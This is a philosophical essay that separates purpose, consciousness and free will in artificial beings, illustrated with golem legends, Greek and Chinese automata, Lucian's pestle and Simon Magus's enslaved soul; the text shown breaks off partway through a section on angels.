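# Can an artificial being act purposefully without consciousness or free will?

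## Three separate questions: purpose, consciousness and free will

Whether a made thing can act for a purpose is an old question in religion and philosophy and a newer one in engineering. Jewish tradition has the golem, a human-like being that a person makes from earth, usually by combining letters or divine names. The Talmud describes an early, similar figure, a man whom one rabbi created and who did not answer when another rabbi spoke to him. Engineers now build AI agents, software that takes a goal from a user and works out the steps. These beings and systems seem to act on purpose, but many people doubt that they feel anything or have free will, and some conclude that the purpose must be an illusion as well. Whether that follows depends on how purpose, consciousness and free will are related, which philosophers dispute.

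An invented case makes the disagreement easier to see. A woman makes a servant out of clay and tells it to fill the barrel in her yard. The servant takes a bucket to the well, walking round a handcart that blocks the path. It draws water, pours it into the barrel and goes back for more. After thirty trips the barrel is full, but the servant keeps fetching water, and by evening the yard and the neighbour's cellar are flooded.

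We can ask what the servant was trying to do, whether it felt anything, and whether it could have done otherwise. People tend to answer all three questions at once. O'Brien's *Intentional agency* suggests that this is because the intentional agents we consider are usually also persons or moral agents, and we notice the features that make them so. A human servant who flooded a yard would have had an aim, felt the water, and been able to stop. Someone who has only ever seen purpose, feeling and choice together will find it hard to say which of them the others depend on.

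### What the servant did

Purposive behaviour is directed at an outcome and adjusts to reach it. The evidence for it here is the servant's detour round the handcart. A wind-up toy would have walked into the cart and kept treading. The overflow makes the servant's purpose less clear, but doesn't show that it has none. Perhaps the servant aims only to put water in the barrel, however much, in which case it does its job perfectly. Or perhaps it aims to fill the barrel but cannot detect when the barrel is full. One could test this by rigging up a bell that rings when the water reaches the rim, telling the servant what the bell means, and seeing whether it stops.

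Quite simple things can have some degree of agency. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile of seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representing its surroundings, having goals, assigning expected values to its options, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this more or less without outside control. Felt experience is not one of the seven. A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system, yet it swims toward light, avoids threats and finds a spot on the reef to anchor. A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and switches itself on when dust builds up. Chai and Railton count both as agents with a low profile, unlike a grain of sand carried by a current, even if the grain follows the same path.

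An intentional action must also be done for a reason, and the usual explanation of it cites the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard account to the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. The agent has a goal and a view about how to reach it, and together these make sense of the act. Davidson added that they must also cause the act in the right way. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and the thought of letting go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused his grip to loosen, but he did not perform an action.

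The servant's pouring is intentional, then, only if it wants or intends the barrel to be full, believes that pouring is a way to fill it, and pours because of both. If it merely followed a rule in the clay ("at barrel, tip bucket"), it might pour the water in the same way without having a reason to.

The standard account also covers the flood, because it allows one event to be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Someone who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar does both things, but only the first on purpose. Likewise, if the servant pours the water intentionally, it also floods the cellar, though unintentionally. If it does nothing intentionally, then on this account the flood is not something it did, and the water reached the cellar through a clay mechanism.

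Moral agency is the most demanding level. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, defines a moral agent, roughly, as an entity that can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does. Toddlers act, but they lack moral concepts, so Semler does not count them as moral agents. To be a moral agent, the clay servant would have to be able to treat the neighbour's ruined cellar as a reason to put the bucket down, and nothing in the story suggests that it can. Semler also warns that writers use the term in different ways. Some mean that a being has duties, others that it is open to praise and blame or answerable to others, and a being may meet one of these conditions without meeting the rest.

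Ordinary English uses the one word "agent" for something that acts purposefully, is conscious or has free will. So the modest claim that a vacuum cleaner acts purposefully can turn into the claim that it can be blamed, without anyone having argued for the second claim.

### What it felt

The word "conscious" is similarly ambiguous, and the philosopher Ned Block (1995) separates two concepts it can refer to in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. One is phenomenal consciousness, which is felt experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Block admits that he cannot define this concept without circularity, and says one can only offer near-synonyms and point to cases such as seeing, hearing or being in pain.

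A state is access-conscious if its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block doesn't consider speech essential, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. So a golem could be mute and still have access consciousness.

Information about the handcart reached whatever steers the servant's legs, but that is not enough for access consciousness, which requires the information to be available for reasoning more generally. The servant could then, for example, decide to push the cart aside before the next trip. Even a servant with full access to facts about the cart might still have no experience of seeing it.

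Block drew the distinction to expose a bad inference. Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex may say they see nothing in part of their visual field, and they cannot reason from what is there or act on it in the normal way. On the usual reading, they lack both kinds of consciousness for that part of the field, and the missing access is enough to describe their failure to use the information. The case therefore doesn't show that experience is what makes information usable, though Block grants that the loss of experience might have caused the loss of access. He objects to inferring from the obvious function of access that experience has the same function, which nobody has shown. Someone who sees a clay servant handle information well and infers that it must feel something would be making the same mistake.

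### Whether it could have stopped

Free will is traditionally understood as a kind of control over choices and actions that makes them "up to" the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives two common and compatible readings of that phrase: the agent is able to choose otherwise, and the agent is the source of what she does.

On a modest definition, free will is the capacity to choose between alternatives and control the resulting action. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defends a version with three conditions: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. He takes ordinary practice as his guide. For example, a judge distinguishes a planned crime from harm that a sleepwalker causes, but doesn't ask whether the planner could break the laws of nature or controlled everything that formed their character.

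"Could have done otherwise" is hard to define. One old analysis holds that an agent could have done otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she chosen to. The servant passes this test too easily. Nothing was holding its arm, so it would have put the bucket down if it had chosen to. The encyclopedia's counterexample is Luke, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he cannot even choose to go outside. He would go if he chose to, yet he clearly isn't free to go.

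A stricter analysis requires that a different choice was possible even with everything up to the moment of choice held fixed. Luke fails this test, as he should. But if determinism is true, so that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, everyone else fails it too. Compatibilists, who think free will can exist even if earlier events determine every later one, therefore need an analysis that excludes Luke but not everyone else, and a modest definition of free will does not provide one.

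The strong definition asks that the agent be the ultimate source of her choices. Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that nobody meets it:

1. When you act for a reason, what you do depends on how you are, mentally speaking.
2. To be truly responsible for the act, you must therefore be truly responsible for how you are, at least in certain respects.
3. For that, you must have consciously chosen to be that way, guided by principles of choice you already had.
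4. But then you must have chosen those principles too, guided by earlier ones, and so on without end.

Strawson argues that to be morally responsible you would have to be *causa sui*, the cause of yourself, and nothing is. He thinks the argument works whether or not determinism is true, because you aren't responsible for random events in your history either. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, replies that common sense supports the demand for self-creation in some places and contradicts it in others, so the argument fails to persuade. List rejects the demand from the outset as unrealistic.

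This dispute hardly matters for the clay servant, because a lack of strong free will cannot, on its own, show that the servant had no purpose. If Strawson is right, the woman who gave the order lacks strong free will as much as the servant does, and she certainly had a purpose. Strawson assumes that people act for reasons and denies only that they are ultimately responsible. A lack of modest free will might show that the servant had no purpose, but that would take a separate argument.

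### Beings with one and not the others

Philosophers test whether concepts are independent by trying to describe something that fits one but not another. This is fairly easy to do for purpose, feeling and free will.

Block imagines an animal that still has experiences after brain damage has destroyed its centres of reasoning and rational control. A more extreme case would be a clay figure that has never moved but feels cold water rising round its feet. This passive experiencer is conscious, because there is something it is like to be that figure. But it has no aim and controls nothing, so it has neither purpose nor free will.

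A philosophical zombie, the reverse case, functions exactly like a human being but feels nothing. In Semler's illustration, a zombie whose hand is put on a hot stove may scream and pull it away, but it has no pain. It has all the access consciousness that we have. It also weighs options and controls what it does just as we do, so if modest free will is a matter of functioning, the zombie has that too. Block describes a robot version that is computationally identical to a person but has a silicon brain that doesn't support experience. He thinks such a case is conceptually possible, though he calls this claim very controversial.

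Another possible being feels but cannot disobey. Suppose the clay servant feels its legs soften in the flood and finds this horrible. If its limbs march on while it struggles to hold them back, the marching is not really its action, and the servant is close to being a passive experiencer with moving parts. A more interesting servant is one like Luke, which pursues the order and finds its own way round the handcart, but dreads the water and cannot choose to stop. It has purpose and feeling but lacks modest free will, at least over whether to obey. It might still be free in small things, such as which side of the cart to pass.

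These cases suggest that the meaning of "purpose" does not include feeling or freedom, but they don't show that anyone could build a zombie. Block suggests that experience might be like the water in a hydraulic computer. An electrical computer could do the same calculations without water, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the water in the hydraulic one does nothing. Perhaps feeling has a function in us that something else could perform in a being made of clay, or perhaps nothing else could perform it. Block thought we knew too little about experience to judge.

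The three questions are also not fully independent. List's definition makes intentional agency a condition of free will, so on his view a being can have purpose without free will, but not the reverse. Strawson's version of self-creation requires *conscious* choice, and if by that he means felt experience, the zombie would not meet this requirement.

### When a definition decides the matter

Whether the clay servant acts purposefully depends on the definition one chooses. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 that even minimal agency requires metabolic self-maintenance, meaning that an agent must keep itself going as a living cell does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on this view bacteria are agents and artificial systems are not. The servant doesn't metabolise, so by this standard it isn't an agent. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance gives the opposite answer.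 Dennett holds that it is appropriate to treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour. "It wants the barrel full and believes there is water in the well" predicts the servant's behaviour fairly well until the thirty-first trip, and "it wants water in the barrel" predicts it throughout.

Barandiaran and Dennett both had reasons for their definitions, and nobody can do without definitions, but a verdict that follows from a definition should not be reported as a discovery about artificial beings. Semler finds the same pattern in the literature on artificial moral agents, where some sceptics argue that moral agency requires consciousness, others seem merely to assume it, and some defenders reach the opposite conclusion by using new, more inclusive criteria. Similarly, several philosophers define free will as whatever control moral responsibility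 requires, which makes "responsible but not free" a contradiction regardless of the facts about anyone. *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will* attributes part of the apparent intractability of these debates to participants using the same terms in conflicting ways.

A substantive answer has to describe purposive behaviour or intentional action without mentioning feeling or free will. It then has to show that some part of that description, such as adjusting to obstacles or having a belief, cannot exist without feeling, or without the ability to choose otherwise. It isn't enough that purpose occurs together with feeling or free will in human beings, since many human traits occur together without one requiring the other.

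Someone who takes the opposite side has a matching burden, and Semler's method offers a fair way to meet it. He lists the capacities that moral agency needs and asks whether each could exist without experience. One example is a woman who believes that Switzerland is a country. The belief leads her to pack her passport, though holding it doesn't feel like anything. The example is persuasive about the belief but is weaker evidence about the clay servant, because the woman is conscious the whole time. The claim that a conscious person can hold a belief without feeling anything is more modest than the claim that a being that has never felt anything can hold one.

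So anyone who says the servant had no purpose because it felt nothing must explain what feeling would have added. If it would have changed the detour, the pouring or the thirty-first trip, the claim can be tested. If everything would have gone exactly the same, they must explain why the same behavior would be an action if the servant felt something but a mere event if it didn't.

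## What golem texts say a made being can and cannot do

Most golem texts are about whether a human maker can or should imitate God, and they mention the made being's abilities only in passing. None was written to separate purpose from feeling. But the being had to have some abilities and lack others, and these are not the same in every text.

The word *golem* occurs once in the Bible, in Psalm 139, where it describes a body that God sees before it has taken shape. The Babylonian Talmud, the main collection of ancient rabbinic debate, uses it for an early stage of Adam. In this passage, which appears with many later ones in Sefaria's *The Golem*, God gathers Adam's dust in the first hour of the day and makes a golem of it in the second. Adam does nothing as a golem, but after he gets a soul in the fourth hour, he stands up in the fifth and names the animals in the sixth.

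### Rava's silent man

Later golem writers start from a story of a few lines in the Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b). Rava, a Babylonian rabbi, claimed that the righteous could create a world if they wished. He then "created a man and sent him to R. Zeira," in the translation in Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025). Zeira spoke to the man, who did not answer. Zeira concluded that the man was a colleague's creation and told him to return to his dust.

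Rava *sent* the man, so he could presumably walk and perhaps find his way to a particular person. That would be purposive behaviour, like the clay servant's trips to the well. But the narrator doesn't describe the journey, and somebody may have led him there. The ending is also unclear. The man seems to obey Zeira's order to "return to your dust", but a later commentator in Sefaria's *Sacred Realms* thinks Zeira must have recited the creating letters in reverse, which would have unmade the man without any obedience on his part.

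The narrator also doesn't explain why the man did not answer. He may have been unable to speak, unable to understand, or unwilling to reply. In *Three Golems I Have Known*, Dauber (2023) calls the scene a Talmudic Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by its conversation, and thinks speech serves here as the mark of a person. A current language model could have answered Zeira. Dauber's reading fits Zeira's reaction, but Zeira infers only where the man came from and does not comment on what went on inside him.

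### The man who argued for his own destruction

A much more capable man appears in a late midrash, a rabbinic retelling of older tradition. The historian Moshe Idel, in *Golems and God*, dates it to between the eighth and eleventh centuries. In this legend, the prophet Jeremiah and his son, the sage Ben Sira, study *Sefer Yetzirah*, the "Book of Creation", a short and cryptic work on how God made the world by combining letters. After three years, a man appears before them with a knife in his hand and the words *YHWH Elohim emet*, roughly "the Lord God is truth", on his forehead. He scrapes away the first letter of *emet*, leaving *met*, "dead".

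Jeremiah asks him why, and he answers with a parable. There was once a builder so skilled that people made him their king. Later others learned his trade, and the people left him for them. God is the first builder, the man explains, and now that Jeremiah and Ben Sira have done what God did, people will leave God for them. They ask what they should do. He tells them to turn backward, and he becomes dust and ashes. (Gershom Scholem, another historian of Jewish mysticism, read the altered words on the forehead as "God is dead". Idel objects that nobody kills the first builder in the parable, and takes the dead one to be the created man.)

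On the standard account of action, the man clearly acts intentionally when he takes a knife to his own forehead, because his belief about what the public will do and his desire to prevent it explain the act. Nobody has told him to do it. In a version from the circle of Judah the Pious, a German mystic who lived around 1200, he says that God killed Adam by erasing a letter and that he wants to do the same to himself. A thirteenth-century kabbalist, or Jewish mystic, retells the parable with an architect whose two pupils set up on their own and take his customers by charging less.

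It is less clear whether the man had a choice. He arrives with the knife already in his hand, so a reader could suspect that someone sent him to deliver the warning, and the author never considers whether he could have kept quiet. Idel writes that the golem "fears" what his creation will do to religion, but in the midrash he makes his argument without mentioning fear, pain or any other feeling.

The created man's eloquence also may not reflect a considered opinion about made beings. Idel notes that earlier in the midrash a heavenly voice permits people to study the book in pairs, while the created man objects to what such study produces. Idel thinks the man's speech came from a different tradition. If so, an author who wanted to forbid making people may have given the ban to the created man because it would be most forceful coming from him.

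Idel looks for that other tradition in the *Nabataean Agriculture*, an Arabic work by Ibn Wahshiyya whose stories, he argues, go back at least to the ninth century. In one of them, an ancient sorcerer makes a man with perfectly formed limbs who cannot talk or think. The man opens and closes his eyes and survives for a year without food. The sorcerer is astonished at how little the man can do. The king forbids the sorcerer to make another man, or even an animal, in case it corrupts the people's faith. In another story, people in China soak dust from a certain mountain until a living man forms in it, who can move but lasts a day at most.

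The king has the same worry as the man with the knife, but the sorcerer's man could never have expressed it. In Ibn Wahshiyya's story the man cannot think, whereas in the Talmud Rava's man only fails to answer. The sorcerer's man is alive, but nothing he does is directed at an outcome, so his behaviour is not purposive.

### How much soul a maker can give

Medieval instructions for making a golem contain very little about what it can do. Eleazar of Worms, a German rabbi who died around 1230, tells the maker to take soil from a mountain where nobody has ploughed, knead it with "living water" into a body, and combine letters over it limb by limb. In a thirteenth-century commentary that Dauber quotes, the maker buries the figure and walks round it 442 times, reciting the alphabets, until it rises alive. If he walks backward, it sinks into the ground and dies. Neither passage describes what the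 finished creature can do.

Kabbalists tried to be more exact by using the Hebrew words for soul. In Genesis, God breathes *nishmat hayyim*, the breath of life, into Adam's nostrils, and Adam becomes a *nefesh hayyah*, a living soul. A few verses later, the animals are also called *nefesh hayyah*. Later writers ranked the words for soul from *nefesh*, the animating soul, through *ruah*, or spirit, to *neshamah*, the higher soul. They could then ask how high a soul a human maker could give a golem.

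Isaac of Acre, writing around 1300, thought that Rava had given his man only the animal and appetitive soul, which dies with the body, and that most people can do no better. He reconciled this story with that of Jeremiah and Ben Sira by arguing that those two had more perfect souls, so they could also draw down a speaking soul and make a wise and intelligent man. Nathan Harar, who Idel believes was Isaac's teacher, had written that Rava did not "yet" merit giving his man a speaking soul, which implies that someone else might. Both kabbalists thus held that an artificial man could in principle speak and reason.

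Others thought no human maker could get that far. In a passage that Sefaria's *Middle Age Golem* attributes to Joseph Ashkenazi, a man can use his own speech to make a golem with a *nefesh*, but he cannot give it a *neshamah*, because that comes from God's speech. Sefaria identifies this Ashkenazi as a scholar who died in 1577 but places the passage among medieval sources, so its date is uncertain. Shimshon ben Shmuel, writing in the early fifteenth century, grants the golem "vitality" but calls it dead because its maker cannot give it speech or knowledge of divine matters. "Dead" here describes the golem's rank, so a golem can be dead in this sense and still move.

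Moses Cordovero, a leading kabbalist of the sixteenth century, also held that a maker could give a golem only vitality. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, he denied that a maker could give it *nefesh*, *ruah* or *neshamah*. His golem ranks lower than Ashkenazi's, which has the kind of soul that animals have in Genesis.

The Talmud commentator Judah Loew of Prague, known as the Maharal, who died in 1609, explained the silence of Rava's man by a general rule that nobody can make his own equal. He argued that even God cannot create another God, so Rava could not create a complete man, and his creature lacked speech. But the rule only requires that the creature fall short of its maker in some way, so it doesn't explain why the creature lacked speech rather than something else, such as the power to make golems.

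Samuel Edels, a seventeenth-century Polish rabbi known as the Maharsha, reasoned in the other direction. According to Jewish Vues, he argued that the golem's inability to speak proves that it has no soul. If "soul" means Isaac of Acre's speaking soul, this is true but adds little, since a speaking soul is more or less the ability to speak. If it means *nefesh*, the argument fails, because animals have a *nefesh* and do not speak. And if speech is the test of having a soul, the man with the knife had one, because he spoke.

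### Servants in Chelm and Prague

According to Idel, nobody stressed a golem's practical use before the legends of the seventeenth century, so the obedient clay servant most people now picture is a late development. In 1625 Joseph Solomon Delmedigo reported a story about the medieval poet Solomon ibn Gabirol, who made a woman to wait on him. When someone denounced him to the authorities, he showed them that she was not a complete creature and took her apart into wood and hinges.

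Polish Jews told of a golem that worked for Elijah, a sixteenth-century rabbi of Chelm, and kept growing until he became afraid of it. His descendants, the rabbis Tzvi Ashkenazi and Jacob Emden, passed down the story. In the account that Dauber quotes, Elijah tears the parchment with God's name from the golem's forehead, and it collapses, scratching his face. In Sefaria's summary, the golem "fought back" and scratched him. In the first version the scratch is a result of the fall rather than an action, but a golem that fights back has an aim that its maker did not give it.

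In another version, which a Christian writer reported in 1674 and Jakob Grimm retold in 1808, the golem has grown so tall that its master can no longer reach the letter on its forehead. In Grimm's telling, the master orders the golem to take off his boots. When it bends down, he erases the letter, and the clay falls on him and crushes him. This golem can follow a spoken order but apparently doesn't understand the order's purpose. Grimm doesn't say, however, so it may understand and obey anyway.

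In the midrash, the man made by Jeremiah and Ben Sira was a threat because he imitated God's work too well. Idel observes that later golems are dangerous because something is wrong with them or with their makers.

Legend attributes the most famous golem to the Maharal. Historians generally regard the story as a literary invention of the early nineteenth century, and no Hebrew book from the preceding three centuries is known to mention it. *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* rejects an attempt to find a hint of the story in the words on his gravestone.

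Leopold Weisel published an early version of the golem story in 1847. His golem chops wood, carries water and sweeps the streets. He writes that such servants need no food, drink or wages, and that "you can scold them and they give no answer." Before every Sabbath the rabbi takes the *shem*, the divine name that keeps the golem alive, out of its mouth. One week he forgets, and the golem becomes enraged, tearing down houses and uprooting trees until the rabbi pulls the *shem* out. Weisel may mean that the golem felt anger or only that it raged as a storm does, and he doesn't give it a grievance or a goal.

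*Qualities of the Golem* retells, without citing a source, a popular Prague story in which the rabbi's wife tells the golem to fill a barrel but not when to stop, and it floods the house. This golem closely resembles the clay servant with the bucket.

The legend owes much of its modern form to *The Golem* (1909) by Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi who forged the text and told readers it had lain in a library for three hundred years. The New Atlantis' *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* describes the golem of this tradition as unable to speak but able to find other ways to communicate, and as perfectly reasonable, if literal-minded. So a golem that cannot speak may still understand some things.

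A second forgery is a letter that Chaim Bloch, who had also reworked Rosenberg's book, published in 1923. In it, the Maharal supposedly explains the golem's spiritual and psychological status. Leiman's *The Letter of the Maharal on the Creation of the Golem* identifies Bloch's letter as a modern fabrication. The Maharal's comment on Rava's man is better evidence of what he thought.

H. Leivick's *The Golem*, a Yiddish dramatic poem of 1921, is mainly about what it is like to be the golem, who suffers, wants company and tries to bargain for it. The golem's spirit begs the rabbi not to create him, so he has a will before he has a body. Once alive, he goes into a cave on the rabbi's orders, and spirits there terrify him. Weeks later he lies outside the synagogue calling for the rabbi, who comes and insists that the golem is now on his own. The golem then destroys buildings and kills several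 people, and promises to stop only if the rabbi stays with him for ever. The rabbi agrees, then takes the golem's life away.

### What golems usually lack

The table compares the texts that show a made being or list its abilities. It leaves out Ashkenazi, Cordovero, the Maharal and the Maharsha, whose comments concern the soul or the silence of Rava's man. "Not said" applies only to the versions described above, and other tellings may differ.

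| Text | Movement | Obedience | Speech | Understanding | Choice | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rava's man (Sanhedrin 65b) | implied | unclear | does not answer | not said | not said | not said |
| Ben Sira midrash | yes | acts without orders | yes | yes | not said | not said |
| *Nabataean Agriculture*, sorcerer's man | opens and closes eyes | not said | no | no | not said | not said |
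| Isaac of Acre on Rava's man | implied | unclear | no | no intellect | not said | appetites |
| Shimshon ben Shmuel | not said | not said | no | none of divine matters | not said | not said |
| Chelm legend | yes | yes, but fights back in one telling | not said | follows orders | not said | not said |
| Weisel's Prague golem (1847) | yes | yes, until it rampages | gives no answer | follows orders | not said | "enraged" |
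| Rosenberg's golem (1909) | yes | yes | no, but communicates | yes, if literal-minded | not said | not said |
| Leivick's golem (1921) | yes | at first | yes | yes | pleads and bargains | terror, loneliness |

In six of the nine rows the being is mute or gives no answer, and in three of those six the author also denies it some form of higher understanding. These are the usual limits, and the being's ability to act is much less in doubt. Storytellers who put a golem to work have it carry water, sweep streets or take off boots. These are purposive acts, and none of the storytellers thinks the golem needs a voice to perform them.

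The authors in the table rarely discuss whether a golem feels, and none denies that it does. Isaac of Acre gives Rava's man appetites without asking whether he feels them, Weisel allows his golem one outburst, and only Leivick dwells on suffering. The golem is therefore not evidence that Jewish tradition believed in an unfeeling being that acts on purpose. Several of these authors imagined a being that works without speaking, but they left open whether it has an inner life.

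The golem texts also rarely address whether the golem could have done otherwise. The "choice" column is almost empty, and the golems that come closest to choosing, Leivick's and the man with the knife, are also the two that speak. Perhaps this is only because an author who wants to show a character choosing usually lets it explain itself.

The texts also describe different beings. The man made by Jeremiah and Ben Sira reasons in parables, while the sorcerer's man cannot think. Isaac of Acre says an exceptional maker can give a speaking soul, but Shimshon ben Shmuel says only God can give speech. The texts differ so much that someone who quotes just one as "the golem" can find support for almost any argument about artificial beings.

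Kabbalists used *neshamah* for a soul with a divine origin, and often connected it with speech and intellect, so "the golem has no *neshamah*" does not mean "the golem is not conscious". Ashkenazi describes these higher souls as hewn from God's Throne of Glory, but this account of their origin doesn't tell us what it is like to have one. In Block's terms, a being without a speaking soul would lack something closer to access consciousness than to phenomenal consciousness, though the match is poor because a mute golem could still have access consciousness.

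Phenomenal consciousness has no clear counterpart in the ranking of souls. If it belongs anywhere, it may belong with *nefesh*, which animals and Ashkenazi's golem both have. Cordovero's golem, which has vitality but no grade of soul, is therefore the best candidate for a golem that feels nothing. But calling it something like a philosophical zombie would require evidence that Cordovero thought feeling requires at least a *nefesh*, and that he expected a being with vitality alone to do everything a person does.

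## Other made or commanded beings in myth and religion

Golem storytellers rarely explain where a golem's purpose comes from, beyond its maker's orders, but storytellers in other traditions are often more specific. Some of their beings act on a command, while others are driven by a mechanism, a captive soul or a mind of their own. Someone watching one of these beings carry water might not be able to tell which kind it was.

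### Hephaestus's workshop

In Book 18 of Homer's *Iliad* (translated 1924), the sea goddess Thetis visits the smith god Hephaestus to ask for armour for her son Achilles. She finds him building twenty tripods, or three-legged stands, with golden wheels that let them roll "of themselves" to the gods' assembly and home again. Nobody has to push them, but they make the trip "at his wish". Hephaestus also turns his bellows toward the fire and tells them to blow, and they blow harder or softer as he wishes and as the work requires. Homer doesn't explain how the bellows detect what he wishes or what the work requires.

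In Homer, golden attendants shaped like young women hurry to support Hephaestus as he limps out to greet his guest. In A. T. Murray's translation, they have understanding in their hearts, speech and strength, and their skill in handiwork comes from the gods. Unlike most golems, they can speak, although they say nothing in this scene. On the standard account of action, an attendant acts intentionally if she takes Hephaestus's arm because she sees that he is lame and wants to keep him upright, but Homer does not state that motive.

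Whether the attendants are following an order depends on the translation. In Samuel Butler's *Iliad* they busy themselves "as the king bade them", but there is no order in Murray's translation or in a third one. If Murray is right, the attendants noticed for themselves what Hephaestus needed. Homer never considers whether they could have chosen not to support him.

In *Politics* I.4, Aristotle uses the tripods in an argument about slavery. He calls a slave a living tool and imagines tools that could do their own work, either on command or by anticipating what to do, like the tripods or the legendary moving statues of the craftsman Daedalus. If shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre by themselves, he writes, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves.

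Aristotle's point is that real shuttles can't weave by themselves, so he isn't claiming that such tools are possible. But he assumes that a shuttle could replace a slave if it did the same work, and he doesn't ask whether weaving requires a weaver who feels anything. A shuttle that saw in advance what to do would need some understanding of the job as well as obedience, and Aristotle doesn't consider whether such a shuttle would just be another slave.

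### Talos and the automaton that winked

Talos, a bronze man, guarded Crete by running round the island three times a day and throwing stones at ships. In the *Library* of Apollodorus, an ancient Greek handbook of myths, he has a single vein running from his neck to his ankles, with a bronze nail closing the end. When the nail comes out, the fluid in the vein drains away and he dies.

Talos seems less like a machine in one of the versions that Apollodorus reports, where the sorceress Medea gets at the nail by promising to make him immortal. The trick works only if Talos wants to live forever, and he is unlikely to have got that wish from an order to guard Crete. Apollodorus also mentions two accounts of Talos's origin. Some people said that Hephaestus gave him to King Minos, and others that he belonged to an ancient race of bronze men, in which case nobody built him as a guard.

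The best-known automaton in early Chinese literature also seems to want something nobody asked it to want. It appears in Book 5 of the *Liezi* (translated 1912), a Daoist work. Tradition credits the work to Lie Yukou in the fifth century BCE, but the text took its final form only in the fourth century CE. A craftsman named Yan Shi brings a companion before King Mu. The king asks who the man is, and Yan Shi replies that he made him. The figure walks briskly, moving its head up and down. It sings in tune when Yan Shi touches its chin and strikes poses in perfect time when he touches its hand.

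Toward the end of the performance, the figure winks at the king's concubines and makes advances to them. The furious king is about to have Yan Shi killed, so Yan Shi quickly takes the figure apart. It is made of leather, wood, glue and paint, with a complete set of artificial organs. Once it is reassembled, the king tries removing the organs. Without the heart the mouth makes no sound, without the liver the eyes cannot see, and without the kidneys the legs cannot walk.

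The song and the poses each follow a touch, but the narrator mentions no touch before the wink. Yan Shi may have built the wink in to show off, or the figure may have been attracted to the women. After seeing the leather and glue, the king stops being angry and takes both the figure and its maker home, so he apparently rules out attraction.

The king's experiments don't justify this. They show that the figure's voice, sight and movement depend on its parts. A man would also fall silent if someone removed his heart, but the king wouldn't conclude that the man had never wanted anything. The king also doesn't find out which organ controls the winking. The narrator assumes that the figure's eyes could see until the king removed its liver, so it could at least take in information through them, but he doesn't say whether seeing the concubines felt like anything to it.

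### Lucian's pestle

In Lucian's *Philopseudes* (translated 1921), a satire from the second century CE, respectable men swap stories of the supernatural. Their host, Eucrates, says that he once travelled in Egypt with a magician called Pancrates. Wherever they stopped, Pancrates would dress a door bar, a broom or a pestle in clothes and say a spell over it, and it would walk off looking to everyone like a man. It drew water, bought provisions and cooked meals.

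Eucrates eavesdropped and learned the three-syllable spell. The next day he tried the spell on the pestle and told it to carry water. When the jar was full, he ordered the pestle to stop and be a pestle again, but it kept fetching water until the house flooded. He then chopped the pestle in two with an axe, and each half picked up a jar and went back to work.

The pestle's behaviour is clearly purposive. It buys provisions, which takes more flexibility than walking round a handcart, and it keeps carrying water even after Eucrates splits it with an axe. Unlike the clay servant with the bucket, which floods the yard because nobody tells it to stop, the pestle carries on after Eucrates tells it to stop in plain words, so its fault isn't that it obeys too well. Pancrates can still stop it, and he turns both halves back into wood when he comes home.

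Perhaps the pestle never understood Eucrates. The spell may make it respond mechanically to the first instruction it gets, and to nothing he says afterwards. This would explain the flood, but it's hard to see how such a pestle could do the shopping.

Another guest, the physician Antigonus, owns a bronze statue of Hippocrates about eighteen inches high. At night it goes round the house making noises, mixing up the medicines and overturning the mortar, especially when the household is late with its yearly sacrifice. Nobody has ordered it to do this, and if Antigonus is right about the timing, it has a grievance and a purpose of its own. The guests accept both stories in the same evening without explaining why the statue acts for itself when the pestle serves its master.

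### Simon's boy

A magician could also get a servant by capturing somebody who already had a mind. Simon Magus, a magician who appears briefly in the New Testament, is a major villain in the *Recognitions* and the *Homilies*, two versions of an early Christian novel. *Persians and Egyptians* (2024) dates their material to the second through fifth centuries.

In the *Recognitions* (translated in *Ante-Nicene Fathers, Vol VIII*), Simon tells two associates that his magic depends on the soul of a murdered boy, which he has summoned with spells, "and by it all is done that I command." One of them asks why such souls don't take revenge on their killers. Simon replies that a soul learns the future when it leaves the body, so it knows that a judgement is coming and decides against revenge for fear of worse punishment there. He adds that the angels in charge of the dead don't let souls out anyway.

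The associate asks how Simon can summon a soul that angels are guarding. Simon says he compels the angels by invoking someone greater. He admits that the guilt is his, because those who suffer violence do not sin, "but we who impose necessity upon them." The boy's soul knows a great deal and has reasons for what it does, but it serves Simon only because he forces it to.

In CCEL's *Simon Magus, Professed to Have Made a Boy of Air*, a later chapter of the *Recognitions*, Simon also boasts that he once made a boy by turning air into water, water into blood and blood into flesh. He considers this a nobler work than God's creation of a man from earth, because making one from air is far more difficult. He says he then turned the boy back into air, but kept a picture of him in his bedroom. His listeners realise that he means the boy whose soul he uses. Simon had not made this boy, who had a life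 of his own before Simon killed him. In the parallel chapter of the *Homilies*, CCEL's *His Wickedness*, the narrator says that other people believed the boast. They would have thought the boy was an artificial being whose purposes came from his maker.

Simon's boy and the pestle both do a magician's work. Readers learn that the boy understands his situation, and that the pestle may not, only from other details in the stories.

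### Angels

Angels usually know what they are doing, but many religious writers leave them little room for choice. A standard rabbinic example is the angels in Genesis who visit Abraham and then go on to Sodom, the city God is about to destroy. In Genesis Rabbah, an early rabbinic commentary translated in Sefaria's *Bereishit Rabba 50 Core Texts*, the rabbis state that an angel never performs two missions and that two angels never share one. So two angels go to Sodom, Gabriel to overturn the city and Raphael to rescue Abraham's nephew Lot. Michael has already delivered his news to Abraham and left.

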